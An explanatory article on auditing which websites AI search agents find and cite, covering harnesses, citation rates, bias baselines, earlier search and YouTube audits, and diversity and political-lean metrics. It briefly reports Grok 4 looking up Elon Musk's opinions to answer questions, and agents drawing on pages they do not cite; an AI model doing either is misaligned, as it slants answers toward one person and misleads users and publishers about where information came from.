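# Auditing which sources language model agents search for and cite

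## How an agent arrives at its sources, and what counts as bias

An audit of an AI agent's sources tests which websites the agent finds and cites, and whether it favors some over others. An agent here is a language model that can call tools and use what they return. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all act as agents when they search the web. The model writes a query, software passes it to a search engine, and the model writes an answer from the pages that come back, usually with links. Those links are citations, and the outlet, site or person behind a page is its source.

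A model reaches the web through two pieces of software, the harness and the search tool. The harness consists of the model's instructions, its list of tools, its limits, and any memory, which is information about the user stored from earlier conversations. The search tool is the engine or interface that takes the agent's query and returns results. Different companies may run the harness and the search tool. If a newspaper never appears in an agent's answers, the cause may be the model, the harness, the search tool or the newspaper's own website settings, and an auditor cannot tell which from the answers alone.

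### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks, "Did the minimum wage rise in Larkton cost jobs?" (Larkton and its outlets are fictional.) The agent sends two queries, "Larkton minimum wage employment effect" and "Larkton restaurant closures minimum wage", and gets five pages for each. The table gives each page a lean score, which places its outlet on a left-right scale, simplified here to −1 for left, 0 for neither and +1 for right.

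| Query | Position | Page | Lean score | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1 | Larkton Courier, news report | −1 | First |
| Employment | 2 | State labor department, job figures | 0 | Second |
| Employment | 3 | Federal Ledger, news analysis | −1 | Third |
| Employment | 4 | University research brief | 0 | None |
| Employment | 5 | Commerce Weekly, news report | +1 | None |
| Closures | 1 | Heartland Record, news report | +1 | None |
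| Closures | 2 | Larkton Courier, restaurant column | −1 | None |
| Closures | 3 | Chamber of commerce, member survey | +1 | None |
| Closures | 4 | Discussion forum thread | 0 | None |
| Closures | 5 | Federal Ledger, opinion piece | −1 | None |

The agent could have answered from its training without searching. It would then have linked to no outlet, and the user would have received anything the Courier's reporters had found out without seeing them credited. Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on 140 of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

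The harness designer controls some of that. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model) can make Claude search more readily or less. Amani and colleagues tested how much such instructions matter by swapping them between OpenAI models, using reconstructions that had appeared on the web. o4-mini searched in response to 478 prompts instead of 634 when it had GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, while GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 to 169 with o4-mini's. The habits that the developer had trained into the models had more effect than the instructions.

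The agent then writes queries, and their wording affects which sources it finds. The query about closures brought up the chamber of commerce and the Heartland Record, but one about wages and poverty would have brought up other sources. In conversations donated by users of the four platforms, Amani and colleagues counted a median of two queries per prompt for Claude and four for Grok. The agents took words from earlier turns as well as the latest prompt, so users influence this step too, often without knowing it. Later queries grew more specific, adding dates, places and names. An agent can even search for one person's views, as Grok 4 did when it looked up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025.

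The search provider then decides which pages to return and in what order. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT received about 14 results per query and DeepSeek between five and six. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. Grok's ten most frequent domains supplied 32.3% of its results, which is a crude measure of concentration. The harness designer can limit the results further. OpenAI, for example, lets programmers restrict a search to as many as 100 domains or block up to 100. According to Anthropic, Claude can also write code that filters the results before the model reads them, so some pages the search returns may never reach the model.

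Publishers can remove themselves from the sources an agent cites. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and The New York Times, although ordinary Google Search returned each of them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a setting that lets a site stop Google from using its pages to train Gemini and support its answers.

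After searching, the agent may open some pages in full. In the trace, it opens the Courier's report and the labor department's figures but not the Ledger's analysis, which it cites anyway. Citing unopened pages is common. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that all five systems cited mostly from search results rather than from pages they had opened. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), an Anthropic agent had a page-fetching tool in all 18 of its runs and never used it. The agent may still have read what it cited, because Anthropic's search results carry page content in encrypted form, and an outsider cannot see how much of a page the model already had. This uncertainty matters to a publisher because a detail far down the page can only help if the model receives it.

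Then the agent chooses what to cite. The citation rate is the share of returned search results that the answer cites, here three out of ten, or 30%. Amani and colleagues measured rates of 1.8% for Grok, 13.3% for ChatGPT, 19.9% for Claude and 34.1% for DeepSeek in the donated conversations. The choice depends mainly on the model and its instructions, but publishers can influence it somewhat through page layout. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) rewrote pages in two versions with the same facts, one in plain paragraphs and one with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists received half a citation more per answer. It was unclear whether structure made a page more likely to be cited at all (the estimated increase was 4.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero).

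An agent may use a page in its answer without citing it. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by results the agent had received but not cited. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already described this gap in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*. In conversations from March and April 2025, Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. OpenAI's models showed almost no gap, which Strauss and colleagues attributed to logs that listed little beyond the cited pages. OpenAI now offers programmers a list of every URL the model consulted, and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations.

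Last, the agent relies on some sources more than others, which the list of links doesn't show. If four of the answer's six sentences rest on the Courier and one each on the labor department and the Ledger, the Courier has gained again. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, measured this by splitting answers into single factual statements and estimating how well each cited page supported them. Within Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above the average of the cited sources, and social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below it. A Reddit thread could appear among the links and contribute very little. The measure is descriptive, as Huang and colleagues stress, and doesn't show whether the thread deserved more weight.

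### Three baselines

Every audit of sources needs a standard for judging bias. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi (2005), in *Measuring search engine bias*, treated bias as the distance between the pages an engine returns and an ideal or fair distribution. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) notes that a broad definition of the ideal "poses problems", and instead uses equal treatment of two opposing views on controversial topics. Audits of agents can use a more modest definition of bias, as a systematic departure from a baseline. The auditor has to state the baseline, so readers can reject it if they find it a poor comparison.

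A conventional search engine is an obvious baseline. The auditor types in the user's question and compares the top results with the agent's citations. Suppose the engine's top three for the Larkton question are the Ledger's analysis, the Courier's report and the labor department's figures. Their lean scores average −0.67, the same as the average for the agent's three citations, so the agent is unbiased by this baseline.

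But engines disagree. Grossman and colleagues compared lists of results by rank-biased overlap, a measure that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists) and gives most weight to the top places. Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against its AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini. They scored only 0.14 against Bing, on a sample of 100 queries, so they had less in common with a rival conventional engine's results than with those of Google's own AI products. If another engine answered the Larkton question with the Heartland Record, Commerce Weekly and the labor department, its average would be +0.67, and the same agent would look strongly left-leaning. Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi approximated the fair distribution by combining several engines, which reduces the dependence on any one of them but does not help if they all lean the same way.

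Bias can also be measured against the pool of available pages. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) does this for political searches on Twitter. Input bias is the unweighted average of the lean scores of all relevant items, which is what a user would see on average if the system picked at random. Output bias is the lean of the results the user gets, with more weight on the top-ranked ones. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

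In the trace, the ten scores add up to −1, so the input bias is −0.10. The running averages of the three citations, down the list, are −1, −0.5 and −0.67, and their mean, −0.72, is the output bias. The difference is −0.62, so the agent that matched the first search engine exactly now leans well to the left of the pages it could choose from.

This baseline treats every page in the pool as equally worth citing, but hardly anyone thinks a forum thread should have the same chance as the official job figures. The result also depends on which pages the auditor includes in the pool. If the pool is the ten returned results, the agent's own queries have already shaped it, so an agent that writes lopsided queries and then cites evenly from the results will pass the audit. A pool of all relevant pages on the web would expose that bias, but nobody outside a search company can easily assemble one.

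The remaining baseline compares the agent with itself after one change. The auditor might give the agent the same ten results and add a memory that the user is a Republican. If it cites the same three pages, the memory has introduced no bias, whichever way those pages lean. The auditor might instead put the Courier's name on the Heartland Record's article without changing the text. If the agent then cites the article when it hadn't before, the name made the difference. This is source preference, which means choosing one outlet's item over an equally good item from another.

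An experiment in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) shows that the last two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about bias. Six models answered election questions from fixed sets of ten results. Each set had three results each from left, center and right publishers, plus one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory. With no memory, every model's first three citations leaned left, by between 0.10 and 0.36 on a scale from −1 to +1. Adding a memory that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable effect. The citations made with that memory were therefore biased relative to the pool, but not relative to those the same agents made without it. Neither comparison explains why the models leaned left.

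Changing one thing is usually the strongest of the three designs for explaining a pattern. Selvam and Ghosh found that their agent cited 85.1% of the pages it first saw at the top of a list of results and 42.8% of those it first saw in fifth place. When they swapped two pages that supported the same fact and left the rest of the conversation unchanged, the higher place added 7.9 percentage points to the citation rate in the main experiment and nothing in a separate check. The two comparisons used different sets of pages, so their results cannot simply be subtracted, but most of the raw gap probably exists because search engines put better pages first. However, the design shows only the effect of what the auditor chose to change.

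Whatever the baseline, a single trace can't establish bias, because bias is a systematic departure from the baseline. Of the 120 ways to draw three pages from the Larkton ten, 22 have a total lean of −2 or lower, so a random draw would lean at least as far left as the agent's citations 18% of the time. Agents also vary from run to run. When Grossman and colleagues sent Gemini the same queries twice, the pages common to both runs made up 46% of all the pages in either on average, compared with 78% for ordinary Google Search. Auditors therefore ask many different questions and repeat each one. Even then, an average can hide bias. An agent that leans left on wages and equally far right on policing has a mean bias of zero, which is why *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* pairs the mean with a version that ignores direction.

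### Source choice and accuracy

Most research on AI citations has tested whether they are correct, meaning that the linked page supports the sentence and the sentence is true. Suppose the Courier and the Record both correctly report that Larkton lost 400 restaurant jobs. A link to either would pass a citation check, but an audit of source choice examines which one the agent links to and whether it always picks the same outlet. Selvam and Ghosh built their experiment on 113 such pairs, each consisting of two pages from one search that both supported the same required fact, so correctness could not explain the agent's choice between them. An agent could also spread its citations fairly and still misreport every page.

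Accurate answers can still give people different impressions of the same policy. The Courier may truthfully report that pay went up and the Record that restaurants closed, and a user who hears only the first will probably judge the policy differently from one who hears only the second. There is evidence that this kind of selection changes opinions. Kulshrestha and colleagues cite an experiment by Epstein and Robertson in which biased search rankings shifted people's voting preferences by 20% or more. Search engine users can scroll past the first result, but few people look beyond an AI summary. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a source inside Google's summary in only 1% of visits. The choice of sources also affects outlets. Strauss and colleagues argue that publishers depend on credit and licensing income when their work answers a question, and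 that systems that use pages without providing either weaken the incentive to produce them.

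## How search engines and recommenders were audited before agents, 2013 to 2024

Auditors of agents took most of their methods from earlier tests of search engines, which grew out of research on racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect discrimination by landlords. In a common version for hiring, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some from "Emily" and some from "Lakisha", and compare the replies. They assign the names at random, so a consistent gap in replies shows that the name mattered.

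In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, while an audit of Google examines a single company, which handled as many as 98% of searches in some countries.

### Five audit designs

The most direct design is a code audit, in which the researcher reads the algorithm itself. Sandvig and colleagues use the example of SABRE, an American Airlines reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. The airline's employees noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight listed, and soon that flight was often one of American's, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 a US regulator required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone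 who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that auditing a platform's code would work for modern platforms. Companies treat their ranking code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Code can also be hard to interpret without the data it runs on. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. To find out, they fed data into it and looked at the results, which is what the other audit designs do from the start.

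A noninvasive user audit collects information about people's ordinary use of a platform, through surveys or software that saves what appears on their screens. It can show what real people see, but it is bad at showing why, because the auditor does not vary the conditions. If poorer users get worse search results, the cause might be the algorithm, their location or the words they type. The auditor must also recruit enough people from the group being studied, and many will not share their searches about health or money.

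In a scraping audit, a script sends requests to the platform and saves what comes back. A journalist at The Atlantic used one to count the 76,897 micro-genres into which Netflix sorted its films. Scraping takes little effort and can cover thousands of queries, but it records only what the platform returns to a script, and people with accounts and histories may see different results. Like the user audit, it also lacks random assignment, which makes it hard to establish what causes the results.

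Sock puppets are artificial users that differ in one trait the auditor controls, so any systematic difference in their results must come from that trait. They can also take on traits that people hesitate to disclose, such as poverty or HIV status. Because the auditor invents their behavior, they show how a platform would treat such a user but not how many real users get that treatment. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues thought the design might prove unworkable in many cases because US computer-crime law could treat using scripts to control the puppets as unauthorized access.

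They preferred a collaborative or crowdsourced audit, which replaces the puppets with paid people or volunteers. A person who runs a few assigned searches is unlikely to break a platform's rules against bots. The drawbacks are the cost and some loss of control, since two people always differ in more than one way.

### Separating personalization from noise

A difference between two sock puppets' results means little until the auditor knows how much results vary by chance. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), which extends a 2013 paper, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues worked out how to measure this variation. Results can differ because search engines constantly update their indexes, answer from data centers whose copies differ slightly, adjust results to the user's location and test changes on some users. Google also let one search affect the next, so searching for "urban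 outfitters" just after "hawaii" brought up the clothing chain's branches in Hawaii.

Hannák and colleagues removed as much of this noise as they could. All their accounts ran the same search at the same moment, from neighboring internet addresses and through the same data center. An earlier search stopped affecting results after ten minutes, so the accounts waited eleven minutes between searches.

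They measured the remaining noise with a duplicate account. To test whether gender affected results, they created a male account, a female account, an account with the gender "other" and a second female account identical to the first. Any difference between the two female accounts was noise, so they counted only larger differences as personalization. They compared the contents of two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either, and the order with Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when the rankings agree completely.

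Suppose a Larkton resident runs ten searches with ten results each, while two new accounts run the same searches at the same time. The resident's results differ from the first new account's in 25 of the 100 positions, and the new accounts' results differ from each other in 13. Subtracting that noise leaves 25 − 13 = 12 percentage points due to personalization. With only one new account, the auditor would have reported 25, more than double the better estimate. The method assumes that noise affects both comparisons equally, so the searches must match in time and place.

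In 2012 and 2013, Hannák and colleagues measured how much search engines personalized results for real people. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and had each user's browser run 80 searches. Each search triggered an identical search from two new accounts. On Google, a user's result was on average 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ from a new account's than the two new accounts' results were to differ from each other. On Bing, the difference was 15.8 points. Top positions varied less than lower ones. On Google, searches for companies and political topics produced the most personalized results, while factual health queries such as "what is gout" produced some of the least personalized.

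To find out which traits were responsible, they used sock puppet accounts that varied in age, gender, browser, location and, through simulated browsing, signs of income, education and ethnicity. Each account ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only being logged in and the location of the IP address measurably changed the results. Most of the personalization that real Google users saw also seemed to reflect location, such as results for nearby branches of a shop.

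The results gave little support to the fear of a "filter bubble", in which an engine shows people only what suits their views. They don't rule one out, since a few weeks of simulated browsing may give Google much less information than years of a real person's searches.

### Separating the pool from the ranking

Twin accounts reveal differences between users, but they miss any bias that every user receives. The split into input bias and ranking bias, used above on the Larkton results, was designed to find it. Kulshrestha and colleagues calculate the output bias of the top r results as

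Output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) / r

where B(k) is the average lean score of the top k results. Subtracting the input bias, the plain average over all relevant items, leaves the ranking bias.

The top result counts in every running average B(k), while the last counts in only one, so in a list of five the top result gets about 46% of the weight and the fifth gets 4%. Suppose five pages have scores of +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1, so the input bias is zero. If the engine shows all five in that order, the running averages are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.25 and 0, and the output bias is 0.58, entirely because of the order.

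Kulshrestha and colleagues could calculate the political lean of the input to Twitter search because Twitter let them collect the tweets that matched each query. They collected 8.2 million tweets for 25 queries during one week of December 2015, when both US parties held presidential debates, and saved the top 20 search results every ten minutes. They scored lean from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic). For the query "Chris Christie", a Republican candidate, the matching tweets leaned Democratic (+0.27), while the top results leaned Republican (−0.14). The ranking bias, which is the results' score minus the tweets' score, was −0.41. An audit of the results alone would have found a mild Republican lean and missed this large shift. For Bernie Sanders, the results leaned strongly Democratic (+0.71), but the matching tweets already scored +0.55.

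Ranking by popularity alone can produce a political bias. When Kulshrestha and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by retweet count alone, the ranking bias for Christie was −0.40, almost the same as under Twitter's own ranking. The most retweeted tweets about him came from Republican-leaning users, so an algorithm that promotes popular tweets would favor those tweets without any information about politics.

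The lean scores are a weaker part of the study. They measure the lean of a tweet's author, based on the accounts the author followed, rather than the lean of the text. When human raters read the tweets, their ratings matched the scores for about three quarters or more of the strongly partisan tweets but had little or no correlation with them for the weakly partisan ones. Most later audits, including those of agents, have a similar problem because they score the outlet instead of the article.

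### What Google showed and what people chose

Google did not give auditors access to its pool of relevant pages, so they had to find substitutes. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, used the results page itself. They calculated each page's average partisan lean twice, once giving the top results more weight and once weighting all results equally, so that any difference came from the order. The pages came from 187 people who installed a browser extension after Donald Trump's inauguration. Robertson and colleagues based each website's lean score on which registered Democrats and Republicans had shared links to it on Twitter, and dropped websites with fewer than 50 shares.

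The audit found little evidence of a filter bubble. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ranking moved the average to the right. The lean also varied with the query and the type of box a result appeared in. But the audit used results Google had already selected as a substitute for the full pool of candidates, so it would not have shown whether Google had left out a whole group of relevant outlets.

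Even the short extracts under each link can add a partisan lean. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, scored the words in Google's extracts and in the linked pages, and found that the extracts generally amplified partisanship. Scoring by outlet would miss this difference, because an extract and its page come from the same outlet.

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, measured how much attention Google gave to a few outlets. Their scraping audit covered Top Stories, a box of news articles in Google's results that then showed three links at a time. Each day they chose queries about trending hard news, and a script ran each query once a minute for 24 hours. Over a month, 188 different queries produced more than 900,000 impressions, or appearances of a link. The browser had no history or account, which kept personalization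 low.

Twenty of the 678 outlets received 52.1% of the impressions, and CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post together received 23.0%. Part of this concentration reflects how many subjects a large newsroom covers. CNN appeared for 106 of the 188 queries, while 313 outlets appeared for only one. But impressions could also be concentrated within a single query. For "rex tillerson", the US secretary of state at the time, 38 outlets appeared and two of them received three quarters of the impressions.

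Left-leaning outlets received 62.4% of impressions and right-leaning ones 11.3%, with the rest unscored. To see whether Google was responsible, Trielli and Diakopoulos used a different substitute for the pool of available articles: those on the same queries in GDELT, a database that monitors news sites around the world. Top Stories had 3.2 articles from left-leaning outlets for every one from a right-leaning outlet. In GDELT the ratio was a little over two, so most of the lean already existed in the available news and Google seemed to add some. This comparison is less certain than the impression shares because about 84% of the GDELT articles came from outlets without a lean score, compared with 32% in Top Stories, and scoring them might have changed the ratio.

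A script cannot show which results people choose. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded what people saw and what they visited, again with a browser extension, during the US elections of 2018 and 2020. They measured exposure (the links on a person's results pages), follows (the results the person visited) and engagement (all the person's web visits, whether or not they began at Google). The table shows the average lean score (on a scale from −1 to +1) for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats.

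| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the engagement gap was as large as the distance between Fox News and Breitbart on this scale. The exposure gap was much smaller, and differences in people's demographics and search terms largely explained it. Similarly, unreliable news appeared on 0.72% of the average participant's results pages in 2020 but made up 1.86% of their news engagement, and a small number of people accounted for most of it.

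Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, led them to partisan and unreliable news. That is probably right for these participants, but the study was observational, so it could not test whether years of earlier search results had helped form their habits. It also compared users with one another, so it would miss a slant common to everyone's results.

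### Taste and recommendation on YouTube

Recommenders are harder to audit than search engines. YouTube's suggestions depend on what a person has watched, which depends partly on earlier suggestions. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) approached this by having 100,000 sock puppets watch videos with a particular political lean and then follow YouTube's recommendations from one video to the next.

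YouTube recommended videos that matched the sock puppets' politics, and for right-leaning puppets the match became closer as they followed more recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme, but a growing share came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. Although that share never exceeded 2.5%, more than a third of the puppets received at least one such recommendation.

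These results show what YouTube recommends to a viewer with a partisan history, but not whether that viewer would have watched fewer partisan videos without the recommender. Someone who wants such videos can search for them, subscribe to channels or follow links from other sites.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, compared what real people watched with what bots watched by following YouTube's recommendations. The bots first watched the same videos as a real person, in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then continued along the person's actual path, while the others chose only from the recommendations, by a fixed rule. Suppose 40% of the videos on the real path were highly partisan, but only 25% of those watched by a bot that relied on recommendations.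 Relying on recommendations would then have lowered the highly partisan share by 15 percentage points compared with the person's own choices.

On average, bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the people they had imitated, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. In another test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside the video lost their partisan lean after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage changed more slowly.

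The two YouTube studies reach different conclusions about the algorithm because they use different baselines, but their findings are compatible. A recommender can offer a conservative viewer mostly conservative videos, as Haroon and colleagues found, and still offer milder ones than the viewer would have picked. Counterfactual bots have their own weakness, because a rule such as always taking the next suggested video ignores taste, whereas a real partisan may pick the most partisan video from a moderate list.

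### What changes with agents

An agent takes over several choices that these studies left to the user or held fixed, beginning with the query. Hannák and colleagues could type identical words into every account, so the wording could not explain any difference. But wording can change results a great deal. In the Twitter study, the output bias was +0.53 for "republican debate", +0.31 for "rep debate" and +0.04 for "#gopdebate", although all three queries were about the same debate. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for the wording to isolate what Google contributes, which makes sense when a person types the query. If an agent writes the query, the same adjustment would remove part of the bias that the auditor is looking for.

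Agents also vary far more from run to run than search engines do. In a pilot test, Hannák and colleagues ran the same 120 Google searches from two identical browsers every day for a week. The average Jaccard index was 0.998, meaning the two lists almost always contained the same pages, although their order varied. For the repeated Gemini queries that Grossman and colleagues ran, the corresponding figure was 0.46. One control run is therefore not enough for an agent, because a single pair of runs may agree or differ by luck. Hagar treats each run as one draw from a distribution and repeats every condition, and likens this to the use of control accounts in search audits. This can take many runs, since halving the uncertainty of an average requires about four times as many. The harness and the user's stored memories, which an outsider often cannot see, can add further variation.

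Finally, the user never sees most of what the search tool returns. Robertson and colleagues could define exposure as the links on a person's screen, and their extension could save the whole results page. But if a Larkton resident asked an agent about the minimum wage, the same extension would save three cited links and miss the other seven results.

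## Measuring diversity, concentration and political lean

To compare an agent with another agent or a search engine, an auditor has to reduce the agent's saved citations, a long list of web addresses, to a few numbers. Some measure how widely the citations spread across outlets. Others measure traits of the outlets, such as political lean, and depend on ratings that many of the outlets dispute.

### How widely the citations spread

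Two hypothetical agents each make 100 citations to ten outlets. Agent X cites each outlet ten times. Agent Y cites one outlet 55 times and the other nine five times each. The simplest measure of diversity, the number of distinct sources, is ten for both, although most of the citations Y's users see are to one outlet.

Shannon entropy takes that into account. If p is an outlet's share of the citations, then

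H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up over all the outlets. Entropy is higher when it is harder to guess which outlet a randomly chosen citation links to. It is 2.30 for X and 1.68 for Y. Those values mean little by themselves, so it helps to convert them into an effective number of sources:

Effective number = e^H

The effective number of outlets is the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same entropy. It is 10 for X and about 5.3 for Y, so Y spreads its citations about as widely as an agent that cites five outlets equally.

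The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squared shares:

HHI = Σ p²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the chance that two random draws from the citations, with replacement, land on the same outlet. It is 10 × 0.10² = 0.10 for X and 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325 for Y. Squaring the shares gives the biggest outlet more influence on HHI than on entropy. Some researchers also use 1/HHI as the effective number of sources, which is only 3.1 for Y, so a study should say which effective number it reports.

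The Gini coefficient measures inequality between outlets. The auditor sorts the outlets from least to most cited and plots the running total of their citations, which gives the Lorenz curve. If every outlet gets the same number, the curve is a straight diagonal. Y's nine least-cited outlets make up 90% of its outlets but get only 45% of its citations, so its curve sags well below the diagonal. The Gini is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. The same number comes from comparing every outlet with every other:

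G = Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, n is the number of outlets and x̄ is the average number of citations per outlet. The result is 0 for X and 0.45 for Y.

But n depends on which outlets the auditor counts. Suppose the search tool also returned pages from 90 other outlets that neither agent cited.

| Measure | X | Y | X, with 90 uncited outlets | Y, with 90 uncited outlets |
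|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sources cited | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number | 10 | 5.3 | 10 | 5.3 |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.945 |

An outlet with no citations doesn't change the entropy or the HHI, but it raises the Gini coefficient. Two agents that behave very differently get almost the same Gini when uncited outlets are included.

Leaving out the uncited outlets can also mislead. An agent that gave all 100 citations to one outlet would have a Gini of zero, because the list would contain no other outlet to compare it with. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) and *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) both count only the domains that appeared. Minici and colleagues got a Gini of 0.61 for both Google News, which showed 291 domains, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet,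 which showed 157.

The effective number is therefore the better guide to how many sources a user hears from. The Gini suits a publisher who wants to know how unequally an agent treats the outlets it could have cited, provided the auditor states which outlets those were. Neither measure accounts for whether the outlets published different things. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, note that lower-quality sites often reproduce Associated Press articles. Copies of one article on ten sites would count as ten sources.

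Auditors can compare two agents' lists of sources using the Jaccard index, as Hannák and colleagues did for search results, but with outlets in place of pages. If X and Y share six outlets, they have 14 between them, and the index is 6/14, or 0.43. Lists of unequal length can't score highly, and a list of ten outlets compared with a list of fifty can reach 0.20 at most. The index also doesn't account for how often an agent cites each outlet, so it would be 1 if X and Y cited the same ten. Yang instead used cosine similarity, which compares the citation counts outlet by outlet and would give 0.55 in that case.

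### Lists of different lengths

Longer lists usually contain more outlets. In Minici and colleagues' data, Google News returned 1,677 results from 291 domains, and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned 860 results from 117. Gemini probably returned fewer domains partly because it returned about half as many results. Dividing outlets by citations doesn't correct for list length, because an agent repeats outlets more as its list grows, so the ratio makes shorter lists look more diverse.

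A better correction is to draw equal-sized random samples. Suppose one agent made 100 citations and another only 20. The auditor draws 20 of the first agent's citations at random, counts the outlets, repeats this many times and takes the average. Ecologists call this rarefaction, and use it to compare the number of species in large and small collections. The average also has an exact formula. For a sample of m out of N citations, the expected number of outlets is

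Σ [1 − C(N − xᵢ, m) / C(N, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses outlet i entirely.

In samples of 20 citations, X has 9.0 outlets on average and Y has 7.1. Both have ten outlets in their full lists of 100 citations, which are long enough to include even Y's minor sources. Small samples also underestimate entropy because they miss rare outlets, so entropy comparisons need equal-sized samples too. Minici and colleagues instead added the number of results to their statistical model, which left their conclusions about diversity unchanged.

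### Lean scores from audiences

Counting outlets says nothing about their politics. One way to score an outlet's lean is by its audience, as Robertson and colleagues did for their Google audit. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, did this for more than 129,000 domains. They matched over 1.5 million Twitter users to US voter records and collected the links those users shared between May 2011 and April 2022. The score is

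Lean = (R − D) / (R + D)

where R is the share of Republicans in the panel who shared a link to the domain, and D is the share of Democrats. If 6% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats had shared the fictional Heartland Record, it would score (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = +0.5. CNN scores −0.13, which means that Democrats were about 30% more likely than Republicans to share it.

Yang and colleagues point out that a score of zero does not mean an outlet is neutral. One reason, visible in their figures, is that the average Democrat in the panel shared 74.9 different domains and the average Republican 54.5. A site that accounted for the same fraction of each party's sharing would score (54.5 − 74.9)/(54.5 + 74.9), or −0.16. By that standard, CNN is very slightly right of the middle. An audit that finds an agent's citations averaging −0.10 should compare that figure with the pool or with another system before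 calling it a left lean.

The score also reflects who shares an outlet's links rather than what the outlet writes. News 9, a local broadcaster in Oklahoma City, scores +0.30, and Wicked Local, a local news site in the Boston area, scores −0.39, which may partly reflect how people vote in Oklahoma and Massachusetts. In his study of AI search, Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning, which puts CNN in the center and Wicked Local on the left. The Twitter data end in April 2022, so newer outlets have no score and older ones may have changed since.

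### Ratings by editors and volunteers

Other scores come from people who read the outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an independent rating site, places outlets on a seven-point scale from extreme left to extreme right. It introduced a weighted scoring system in January 2025, but its *Methodology* page says that rating bias requires human judgment and that there is no generally accepted formula for it.

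Political lean scores based on audiences broadly agree with those from raters but differ on many outlets. Yang and colleagues compared the DomainDemo scores with others using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the outlets in the same order. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.94 with other scores from social media audiences. It was 0.77 with MBFC, 0.74 with AllSides, a company that also rates media bias, and 0.49 with ratings by crowd workers. An agent could therefore lean left by one score and show no lean by another.

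NewsGuard, a US company, mainly rates reliability. Its journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, which *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists with their weights. Not repeatedly publishing false content is worth 22 points, gathering and presenting information responsibly 18, and correcting errors 12.5. NewsGuard advises caution with sites below 60. It records political orientation separately, as a coarse label. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) criticizes NewsGuard for leaving politics out of the criteria, because political alignment helps explain why people create misinformation and is comparatively hard to disguise.

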